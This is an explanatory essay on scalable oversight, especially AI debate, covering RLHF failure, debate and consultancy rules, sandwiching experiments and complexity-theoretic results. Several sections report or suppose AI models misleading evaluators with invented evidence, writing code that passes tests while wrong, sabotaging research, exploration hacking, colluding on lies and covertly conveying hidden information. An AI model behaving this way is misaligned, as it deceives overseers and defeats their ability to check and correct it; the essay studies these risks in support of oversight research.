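# Can a less capable judge oversee a more capable AI? Knowledge, structure and the limits of debate

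## What a less capable overseer is asked to do

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than its overseer, the person or model that checks its work. The overseer evaluates what the system produces, either to train the system or to approve or reject the output. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. Some proposed methods build the answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones, and others train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. A prominent approach sets AI systems against each other. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the idea behind this approach as using competition to bring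 out information a weaker judge may miss.

Suppose a hospital manager with no training in statistics asks an AI system whether a home-visit programme has cut readmissions. The system cleans the hospital's records, fits a model and returns a twelve-page report concluding that readmissions fell. But the study leaves out the patients who quit the programme early, who were the sickest. A statistician who went through the code would find this flaw in an afternoon. The manager sees a tidy report and has to decide whether to accept it. AI safety researchers have a similar worry. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI research agent that might sabotage research at the AI company where it works, for example by producing false results.

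### Why approval stops working as a signal

A common way to train language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person short of time approves of it, and the automatic reward that stands in for that person during training. Training optimizes only the automatic reward, so correctness improves only to the extent that the reward and the person's approval track it.

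Let *c* be the share of the system's studies that are correct, *a* the chance that the manager approves a correct study, and *b* the chance that she approves a flawed one. Her approval rate is *ac* + *b*(1 − *c*), which increases with *c* in proportion to *a* − *b*. If she cannot tell correct studies from flawed ones that look correct, *a* equals *b*, and a larger share of correct studies does not raise the approval rate. The system can still gain approval by making its flawed studies more convincing, which raises *b*.

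Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's work before and after RLHF, allowing three minutes for each answer to a reading question and ten for each short program. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one reading set-up, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times. The trained model cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence. On the programming task, it wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed the tests its evaluators thought to run.

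These were small models, and the evaluators lacked time more than ability, since readers without a time limit had already established the right answers. The manager lacks training, and ten more minutes would help her little. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two kinds of task that are easier to supervise than hers. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and there are others they cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Her task belongs to a third kind, where an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to detect at all. Jan Leike, in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, adds that the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate does not grow with AI progress, and he expects RLHF to begin failing once tasks exceed that level.

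Developers can have an AI judge do the rating, but the same algebra applies if that judge cannot tell the two kinds of study apart. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that an AI judge may have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may be able to exploit it.

### Debate and consultancy, turn by turn

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise answers that a person cannot judge directly.

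1. Two AI systems receive the same question, here "Did the programme cut readmissions?"
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. A possible instruction is that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. Each system is out to maximise its own chance of winning, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

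Suppose system A answers yes and system B answers no. B objects that the study leaves out everyone who quit. A replies that hardly anyone quit. B then points out that the hospital's own files list 400 patients enrolled but only 270 in the analysis. The manager can compare those two numbers even though she cannot run a regression. A may reply that the missing patients were no sicker than the rest, and the exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind. The debate follows only one line of dispute, because refuting a single claim is enough to win. Once training is done, the developer can stop after step 2 and take the answer, since the debate was meant to shape the training.

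All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They prove a theorem about idealised players and judges, but say the claim about real ones has to be tested by experiment.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives rules for debate that people could follow in practice. The judge sees a question with two possible answers and gives a starting probability for each. Two debaters, randomly assigned to sides by the researchers, write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then speak in rotation. Each turn is limited to 750 characters, and a debater may use up to 250 of them for verified quotations from a source text. At each turn the judge may end the debate or accept a small penalty to continue.

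The scoring rewards judges for accuracy and speed, and debaters for persuading the judge. A judge who continues *t* times and finishes with probability *p* on the correct answer scores log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. If she continues twice and finishes 80% confident in one answer, she scores about −0.42 if that answer is right and about −2.42 if it is wrong. A judge does best on average by reporting what she believes. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's side.

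In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge asks questions until she wants to stop. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They intended this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true from false and training produces a model that only sounds truthful. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that assigning the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy easy to beat. They therefore also studied open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and open debate, where one debater does the same and the other argues the opposite side.

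Ordinary use of an AI system already resembles consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for anyone who must decide whether to accept one model's answer. The manager with her twelve pages is a judge in an open consultancy, even if she asks no questions.

### Substance, form and two meanings of "structure"

When the manager compares 400 with 270, she is judging substance, which means deciding from her own knowledge or investigation whether a claim is true. Judging form means deciding whether an argument is consistent and its steps follow, while leaving open whether its claims are true. Suppose B argues that the method gives sound results only if quitting is unrelated to health, that the two are related in these records, and that the results are therefore unsound. The manager can see that the conclusion follows, but she doesn't know whether the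 method really requires that condition.

Irving and colleagues take this much further with the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never encountered. One debater says that a particular lemma contains the first mistake, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one inference about functors and adjoints, terms the judge doesn't know. If both debaters accept the premises and disagree only about the last step, she may still be able to see that the step follows, and so name a winner. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, and whether a debater could slip in a flawed step that looks logical.

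The judge cannot settle such a dispute by checking the form of the argument alone, because a valid argument can have false premises. The evidence for the premises is that the opponent did not challenge them, despite standing to gain by attacking a false one. This evidence comes from the rules of the debate rather than from the judge's logic.

"Structure" can mean the rules of the game, which set who speaks, what the judge sees and how each party is rewarded, and are meant to make honesty the winning strategy. It can also mean the form of the argument, laid out in steps for the judge to inspect. A protocol can depend on its rules without using argumentative form at all. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two automated players were shown a handwritten digit and claimed different labels for it. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a small image classifier that acted as judge,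 without making any arguments. The classifier did much better with the four or six pixels they revealed than with pixels picked at random.

Bowman (2023) describes a version in ordinary language in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Debaters and judge talk freely, and the debaters back their factual claims with evidence that the judge can check. Even if one side argues better, the judge stays at fifty-fifty unless that side has given her fully satisfactory reasons. She therefore still judges the substance, with an opponent there to point out whatever she might overlook. Bowman wants an opponent as well as this demanding standard because, he says, the standard alone would depend too much on human reasoning being infallible.

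A protocol can also have form without the contest, as when a single system writes out a proof and a checker goes through it line by line. The kind of structure a protocol uses determines what would count against it. If people are poor at following logical steps, the judge of the thousand-page proof is less reliable, but the pixel game is unaffected. Both protocols are less reliable if a skilled liar can regularly beat an honest opponent.

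### Testing oversight while someone still knows the answer

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* observes that the tasks that call for scalable oversight are, by definition, ones where people struggle to evaluate performance. This makes it hard to tell whether an oversight method has worked. Researchers get round this by recreating the situation with questions whose answers they know but withhold from the overseer.

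Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design, sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues worked it out in detail. The model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. They use the oversight technique being tested to work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result only at the end. This process is the inner loop, and an outer loop repeats it with improved techniques. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed large amounts of both research and unreliable material. In the hospital, managers would vet AI-made studies, and statisticians would grade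 the managers' verdicts at the end.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their own trial. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Even so, it was hard to ensure that the participants were less capable than the model. In each of the two groups of five, one person scored far higher without the model than the other four did (84% against 57% on exam questions) and beat the model's best result. The researchers excluded both people from the results.

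The non-experts stand in for humanity at a time when AI systems outperform its best specialists. Bowman and colleagues' goal is a technique that works on the first attempt at that time, when there will be no experts to grade the results. Sandwiching can build confidence in a technique, but only by testing it on tasks that some people have already mastered.

The experimenter also has to decide what the judge should lack. One option is an information gap, where the debaters have seen something that the judge has not. Irving and colleagues suggested using greater knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning when AI systems were mostly weaker than people. Michael and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of hard reading questions about long stories, and let only the debaters read the story. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge was no help, and one round of debate could reveal at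 most about 1.8% of an average text. The hidden story represents everything an AI system knows and its overseer does not, but the judge could have understood any page of it if allowed to read it. Bowman points out that a long enough debate would quote the entire story, and the judge could then read it and ignore the debaters.

With a capability gap, both sides have the same material, but the judge can work out less from it. Kenton and colleagues call the hidden-text limit artificial because they expect superhuman systems to differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well. They therefore added mathematics, science and logic questions, which weaker models judged with nothing hidden from them. On these questions, the benefit of debate over letting the judge answer alone was less clear. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise shows its judge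 both the problem and the proposed answer. Bowman describes a set of questions that creates such a gap between people. A physicist with half an hour and a search engine does badly on its chemistry questions.

These tests come closer to the manager's position, since she has all the records but cannot interpret them. But most use a weak model in place of a human judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that its judge and the model being trained have similar architectures and training data, and that a gap between people and a superhuman system may produce different kinds of failures. Kenton and colleagues also say that the strong models in their study were far from superhuman in many respects.

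### Three views

Irving and colleagues hope that good rules and two strong debaters will let a judge reach true verdicts on matters far beyond her own abilities. Others hold that no rules can make up for a judge's ignorance, because someone who lacks the concepts in dispute cannot tell whether an objection has been answered. A third view is that the outcome depends on how large the gap in ability is and how much effort checking takes. Along these lines, Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people could often assess any one action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it, so the practical limit is how much checking they can do per action.

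## The case that good rules can replace the judge's knowledge

Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on a short chain of reasoning:

1. A false answer to a hard question has a false part. If every supporting claim were true and the answer followed from them, the answer would be true.
2. An opponent as able as the liar can find the false part, and has a reason to expose it, because doing so wins the game.
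3. When the opponent picks out one part, the dispute shrinks. After enough rounds, what remains is simple enough for the judge to settle.
4. The judge settles it correctly.

If all of this holds, a debater who honestly defends the true answer cannot lose, and one who opens with a false answer will lose to a good opponent. To win, both debaters should therefore look for the truth. The judge doesn't have to understand the original question, as long as she answers the last and smallest one correctly.

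### Narrowing a dispute about a million numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who debate a count of prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰). The right answer is 82,025. The judge can add and can test whether a given number is prime, but she doesn't have time to test a million of them.

Alice answers 82,026. The rules require her to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, where the true counts are 43,390 and 38,635. Her two figures must add up to 82,026, or the judge will notice, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half where she is wrong, and she has to split that half's count again. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which Alice says is prime and Bob says is not. The judge tests it and Alice loses. If she had answered 82,025 and told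 the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

The same method works for a step-by-step process. Alice states how a simulation ends and where it stood halfway, and Bob says which half contains an error. They keep halving the disputed part this way, so a billion steps take 30 rounds. The method fails if the steps involve chance, because Alice can choose random events that each look plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely outcome.

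When the parts add up to the whole, as these counts do, a false total must have a false part. Evidence often does not combine so simply. Suppose the case for the hospital's home-visit programme consists of a regression, a survey of nurses and the experience of two other hospitals. Each item could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, because the three together are too weak to support it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether narrowing gives the right result in such cases. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each item, so that an opponent can attack a weak item only if the other side has overstated it.

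Bob's ability matters even more. If he guessed at every split, and Alice had hidden one error among the million numbers, he would reach it about once in a million debates. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that Bob has to work out which of Alice's sub-claims is false, which may take far more computation than Alice needed to produce them. They consider this a serious obstacle when debaters have limited computing power, as all real debaters do. A liar can exploit it with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate with a feasible amount of computation.

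*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) raises the related objection that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Irving and colleagues would get equal ability by having one model play both sides. They also suggest letting each side see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make a deliberate lie easy to notice, though not necessarily easy to refute. They expect the incentives to produce truthfulness, which is why they want the two sides to remain rivals. If the developer rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, the two could agree on lies that fit together, and the developer has no independent definition of honesty to catch them with.

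A dispute in ordinary conversation does not narrow by itself. *Writeup* describes debates between people that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They settled on short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In the early free-form debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones to change the subject. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably.

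Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. The debaters had to choose one disputed claim, the next round dealt only with that claim, and whoever won the last round won the whole debate. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. So the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater questions several copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate that cannot communicate with one another. A liar who has not worked out the details in advance gives inconsistent answers, which the questioner can quote to the judge. Barnes and colleagues thought this helped in practice, but they were still looking for a format in which judges would be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

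### One path through the tree of possible debates

Each statement in a debate allows several replies, and each reply allows several more, so the possible debates on a question form a tree. In the prime-counting game, Bob chooses between two halves at each of 20 splits. The tree therefore has 2²⁰ leaves, one for each of the roughly one million numbers in the range. The judge follows a single path from the root and checks only the leaf at the end of it.

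One leaf is enough because at every split Bob chose the half that he expected to defeat Alice. If Bob plays perfectly and still ends at a number Alice is right about, she was right about all of them, because otherwise he would have ended at one she was wrong about. Whether the answer is correct still depends on the whole tree, and the path is evidence about the tree only if the players are strong. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching one game of Go between two professionals. She cannot evaluate their moves, but she can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

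They also give the everyday example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, these two statements are enough, because Alice's answer wins only if Bob cannot name a better one. But Bali may have a drawback the judge hasn't noticed. Alice says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt certain after each of these statements and been wrong. The debate therefore ends when one debater resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change her mind, not when she feels ready to decide.

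The rules are harsher than those of a normal discussion. If Alice gives up on Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural between people who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind systems that have already found their best arguments through training.

A single debate between untrained systems is therefore weak evidence that the winning answer is right. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers behind the physics debates, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if you ran debate just once, you'd have no particular reason to believe the answer. She expects a model trained for a long time to win debates to end up giving correct answers.

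Some questions will be too hard to settle within the limit on turns. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits this and can justify it. If Alice claims that a board game will last too long to resolve in 100 moves, she has to prove it by holding out for 100 moves against an opponent who is trying to finish. If the judge accepts such claims too easily, the debaters will claim ignorance about everything.

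### What the PSPACE theorem covers

To state the argument mathematically, Irving and colleagues model the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a program can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI system gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also answer the questions in NP, such as whether a school timetable without clashes exists.

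A second system that may reply extends the range to questions of the form "Is there a statement that no reply defeats?" Each further turn adds another layer. The answer to the question *q* is yes if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Here *H* is the judge's verdict, Alice chooses *x*₀, *x*₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the statements in between. In words, Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to whatever Bob says at each turn, so that the judge decides for her.

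If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on turns and the exact count of primes in an exponentially large range. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. The proof that debate covers PSPACE takes only a few lines, because games of this kind are one standard way to define the class.

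The theorem is that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a suitable polynomial-time judge. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem, while a hospital has to work with the manager it has. Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They say that whether people are above that level is an empirical question.

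Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols for systems that involve chance. Under these protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomially many simulation steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many.

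### The pixel experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues reported numerical results for only one experiment, the pixel game with handwritten digits. They first trained a classifier, which acted as the judge, to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-zero pixels. In each game, one player argued for the true label and the other for a false one. The players could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

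| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its label | Debate, liar commits to one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures show how often the classifier chose the true label. In the last column, the honest player got credit for an image only if the true label beat all nine false ones in separate games. The liar still did much worse when it had to commit to a label, because it could no longer switch to whichever wrong one the revealed pixels favoured. This rule change made a large difference to the results without any change in the judge's abilities.

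The rule that players could reveal only non-zero pixels also helped the liar, because the honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where the 8 would have a white line. The successful lies in the six-pixel game concentrated on the digits 8 and 9.

The experiment gives only limited support for debate. The players used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the classifier, and did not learn anything. The results are compared with random pixels, so they do not show that a contest is better than one honest player choosing all the pixels.

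Irving and colleagues also played a version with people, in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could talk freely to a judge who did not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel per game. If one debater, Alice, lies about the colour of a spot, the other, Bob, can expose her by revealing a pixel there, so if he doesn't, he is admitting that she told the truth. One pixel can therefore keep a debater honest across many statements. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie once the players knew how the game worked, but they played it only informally.

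### How little the judge has to read

A judge who can check any single step of a debate may still lose track of a hundred of them. Irving and colleagues imagined a judge who can follow only three statements at a time, and noted that the PSPACE result would still hold. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the input and the transcript, to decide every debate about it correctly. The definition does not limit how much the debaters write.

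Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired. Alice claims that the final output is 0.

1. Alice writes down the output of each of the *s* gates.
2. Bob either accepts her list or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. He may also name the final gate if Alice has written a 1 there, contradicting her own claim.
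3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob has named, which takes log₂ *s* bits.
4. She then reads three more bits, the output that Alice wrote for this gate and its two inputs. If Bob's objection is right, he wins, and otherwise Alice does.

If the final output is 0, Alice can write down the correct values and Bob will find no faulty gate. If it is 1, she has to get at least one gate wrong, because computing every gate correctly from the input would give a 1. The judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits in total. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Bob's 20 bits narrow the dispute to one gate, just as his 20 choices between halves narrowed it in the prime-counting game, except that he now makes all the choices at once.

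If a polynomial-time judge could decide a debate by reading all of it, Alice can do that judge's work too. She writes out the computation that leads to the judge's verdict, and Bob points to a faulty step. If the original judge's program corresponds to a circuit of *n*ᶜ gates, where *n* is the length of the input, a new judge who checks that step needs to read only *c* log₂ *n* + 3 bits. This is *O*(log *n*), meaning at most a constant times log *n*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions a judge can decide by reading *O*(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows a fixed hint for each input length.

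Other rules could not reduce the reading much further. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on what she has read so far, has fewer than 2^ℓ places she might look. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* bits of the input, she needs to read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for an input of that size, however complex the problem, but a harder problem may need more. If the judge's program has *n*² gates, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still very little.

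The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters. This is a mild condition for the circuit, since two ordinary computers can evaluate a million gates. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the debaters would have to play perfectly in a game with exponentially many possible positions.

The function in dispute must also be fixed in advance and known to everyone. The hospital manager could use the circuit debate to check that the system's code produces the numbers in its report. But the circuit doesn't compute whether the study should have left out the patients who quit. For this kind of debate to settle that question, someone would first have to write down a function that captures what it means for the programme to have worked.

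Finally, the judge must read every bit correctly. If she misread each of the 23 bits with an independent chance of 1%, she would get them all right only about 79% of the time. Rereading could correct random slips, but not an error she makes every time on the same kind of question. The number of bits also doesn't measure her effort. Whether "the missing patients were no sicker than the rest" is true takes only one bit to answer, but a statistician might need an afternoon to work it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when the judge has to make value judgements, and whether debates between real language models require as little reading as the theorem predicts.

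### Honesty can win without being the only way to win

These theorems show that the debater on the true side can win by arguing honestly, whatever the other debater does, but the strength of this guarantee varies between protocols. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In it, every dishonest strategy has a reply that defeats it, but the right reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. In Li and colleagues' protocol, one honest strategy works against every opponent. They say that such a strategy is much easier to reach in training, but their proofs do not test this claim about practice.

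Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth whenever neither can gain by changing strategy, but they list this as a further claim that the PSPACE theorem does not establish. Suppose Alice has given the correct number of primes and defends it perfectly. Bob then loses whatever he does, so he has nothing to gain by being honest.

The winner also has some freedom in what to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a debate in which Alice estimates, round by round, the probability of each next step in a computation. Bob may challenge an estimate, but the judge upholds the challenge only if the error exceeds a set tolerance. Alice can therefore shift her estimates slightly up or down to convey information about something the judge never asked about. These small shifts do not affect who wins, but the total information she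 conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the hospital, a debater could win with true objections to the readmissions study, leading the manager to a correct verdict on it, while choosing the objections that also make her think badly of a rival programme.

Training may not find honest strategies. Irving and colleagues describe how it could go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest and, in the process, to point out flaws. Once there are no more lies to expose, they forget how to expose them, and one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by having a model also play against earlier versions of itself. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind also has reason to risk a lie. Graded scores from the judge would make this less attractive.

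A system might also influence its own training through exploration hacking, in which a debater holds back its best answers so that training can't reinforce them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem. Buhl therefore treats debate as only one ingredient of a sound training signal. The others are a guarantee that the systems explore their options properly, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good input from the human judges.

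## The case that a judge cannot oversee what it does not understand

The prime-counting debate ends with a number the judge can test, and the circuit debate with a gate she can check. One can accept the mathematics behind both and still doubt that most real disputes end in anything so simple. The doubt rests on three premises: a dispute may depend on a concept the judge lacks, she may be unable to learn it in the time she has, and she may be unable to observe anything else that would show which side is right. If all three hold, her verdict is a guess, and the systems learn in training to influence it.

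### The box that makes electricity forever

Rohin Shah and a user called bhauth argued about this in 2024 in the comments under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the company's safety research. Shah is one of the leaders of the team whose work the summary describes.

bhauth began with two objections. The first was that a person can be right that something is unlikely without being able to say why. A debater can use only what it can put into an argument, so a debate leaves out part of what the system knows. Shah strongly agreed and said that his colleagues were working on the problem. The second objection was that an argument may depend on how rare something is, which can be too expensive to check. Here Shah was less convinced. He asked how the system knows that the thing is rare, and why it can't explain that to the judge. To show that snow is rare in Africa, he would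 point to weather records or to the Equator. He wouldn't travel to random places and look for snow.

bhauth replied with an example. An inventor has a large box that supposedly produces electricity endlessly. Your boss thinks it works, and you debate the inventor in front of him. You say that perpetual motion machines are known to be impossible, but the boss has never come across this class of machine or the reasoning about it. The inventor plugs in an appliance, the box powers it, and the boss is very impressed. If you suggest looking at other machines to see whether any of them runs forever, the inventor points to the sun. It has given off energy for as long as anyone has watched it, and so have the stars. Nobody can wait for them to burn out.

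Everything the inventor shows the boss is real. The box produces some electricity, and the sun keeps shining. To see that neither fact supports the claim, the boss must understand that even a very large source can run out.

Shah suggested several ways the boss could respond. The simplest is to point out that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A short demonstration would look the same whether the box makes only some electricity or makes it forever, so the boss should think it quite likely that the box makes only some. He doesn't need to know any physics to see this, but it leaves him unsure about the box rather than confident that the inventor is wrong.

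Shah's main answer was to break the theory into parts:

- Energy can be neither created nor destroyed, only changed from one form to another.
- Electricity is a form of energy.
- The box does not contain an infinite source of energy.
- Together, these three claims imply that the box cannot produce electricity forever.

The inventor has to dispute at least one of them, and the debate continues on that claim alone, as in the narrowing argument. Suppose he disputes the first. You divide it again into claims that people have tested the principle many times, that the confirming results outweigh the others, that scientists overwhelmingly accept it, that theory strongly supports it, and that all this justifies high confidence. After a few more rounds, the dispute might be about the result of one experiment, which the boss can run himself.

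The boss still doesn't know why perpetual motion is impossible, and in Shah's view he doesn't need to. Shah thinks a main point of debate is to oversee claims well "without giving the judge an understanding of those claims", so he denies the first premise. The last question doesn't have to involve a concept the boss lacks, even though the original question does.

bhauth thought that this was where they really disagreed. An experiment shows what one machine did. To get from a practical number of experiments to a conclusion about every possible machine, a person needs abstractions such as potential energy, entropy and Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries in the laws of physics. Without them, the boss would have to consider each type of machine separately. He might watch a thousand machines run down and see a thousand unrelated failures, none of which had the inventor's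 new design.

The last item on Shah's list is the claim that the tests, the consensus and the theory together justify high confidence. A clever inventor would accept every test result and dispute only this inference. The debate would then be about how far the results of tests on some machines apply to others. The boss can check a voltmeter, but that question is hard to judge without knowing what the machines have in common.

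The claim about scientific consensus avoids this, because the boss can find out what physicists think without learning any physics. bhauth wanted to exclude appeals to consensus. A superhuman system may know many things that no authority the boss trusts has accepted. Shah thought a larger debate could probably still succeed, but he found it hard to describe because he didn't know in enough detail why people believe in the conservation of energy.

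bhauth also objected that the first claim on Shah's list is not quite correct, because of Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*². Mass can turn into other forms of energy, so the law holds only if mass counts as energy too. This doesn't rescue the inventor. If a ten-kilogram box could turn all of its mass into electricity, it would run a one-kilowatt heater for about 28 million years and then stop. But the inventor could truthfully tell the boss that your law is inaccurate as you stated it, and the boss would not know that the correction makes no difference to whether the box can run forever.

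### Asking the inventor again

Shah suggested another way to help the boss without teaching him physics. You and the inventor are copies of the same AI model with the same information, so you can use cross-examination, as in the physics debates at OpenAI. You ask a copy of the inventor that doesn't remember the debate whether perpetual motion machines are possible, and it says no. The boss can see that this conflicts with the inventor's answer, even if he doesn't know which answer is right.

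bhauth pointed out that if both debaters are the same AI, the same should be true of both. Shah answered that an honest debater gives the same answer in every context, and only a dishonest one has to change it. bhauth then asked why anyone would hold a debate if an honest debater were available, since they could simply ask it. But Shah was not assuming that the developer already has one. As in the theorems, the rules are meant to make honest play win, so if inconsistency costs a debater points, he expects training to favour honesty.

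This is a reply to the third premise, that nothing else the judge can observe will tell her who is right. bhauth doubted that a developer could define the penalty. A debater would now have two objectives, winning the argument and keeping its position on every sub-argument. It is unclear how to count sub-arguments that all depend on one further claim, or whether a debater arguing the opposite side should accept the same sub-arguments.

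Cross-examination can reveal only a difference between what a system claims in the debate and what it says elsewhere. If the inventor sincerely believes in the box, his answers will be consistent. Shah accepts this but doesn't think debate has to solve it, because the aim is the best answer given the AI's knowledge, which may not be the true answer. A system that has learned to tell the same lie in every context would also pass cross-examination.

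### Whether anyone can learn any concept

bhauth then made the case harder. Suppose the boss asks what energy is, and nobody can explain it to him. Shah replied that he did not need debate to work in that case. He thinks of debate that works at any level of ability as depending on a universality assumption, which rules out concepts that the judge can never understand. On this assumption, a person can grasp any concept given enough time and enough explanation.

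The universality assumption contradicts the second premise, that the judge cannot learn what she needs. Shah said he wouldn't be much bothered if it were false, because he doesn't expect such a large gap between debaters and judges in practice and thinks developers should keep it small. bhauth thought such gaps already exist between people whose IQs differ by about 35 points, but gave no evidence for the figure. Shah answered that arguments between people are far more limited in time than the debates he had in mind. People also usually want the other person to understand their position, which debate doesn't require.

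The "enough time" condition is a problem for developers. The boss might understand energy after a year of evening classes, but training a system can require thousands of verdicts, each on a different subject. A judge who has an hour per debate will lack some concepts, even if she could eventually learn them all. No test with a time limit can refute universality either, because someone can always reply that the judge needed longer, so it gives little guidance about any particular judge.

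The boss would also be learning about energy from two debaters who both want to win. The inventor would choose an explanation that made endless electricity seem possible, and the boss would need some knowledge of physics to prefer yours. He might wrongly believe that he understood. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a related effect among people checking facts in AI output. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but also seeing details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much, which made them less accurate overall. The study concerned AI assistance rather than debate, but it shows that further explanation can make a judge's decisions worse.

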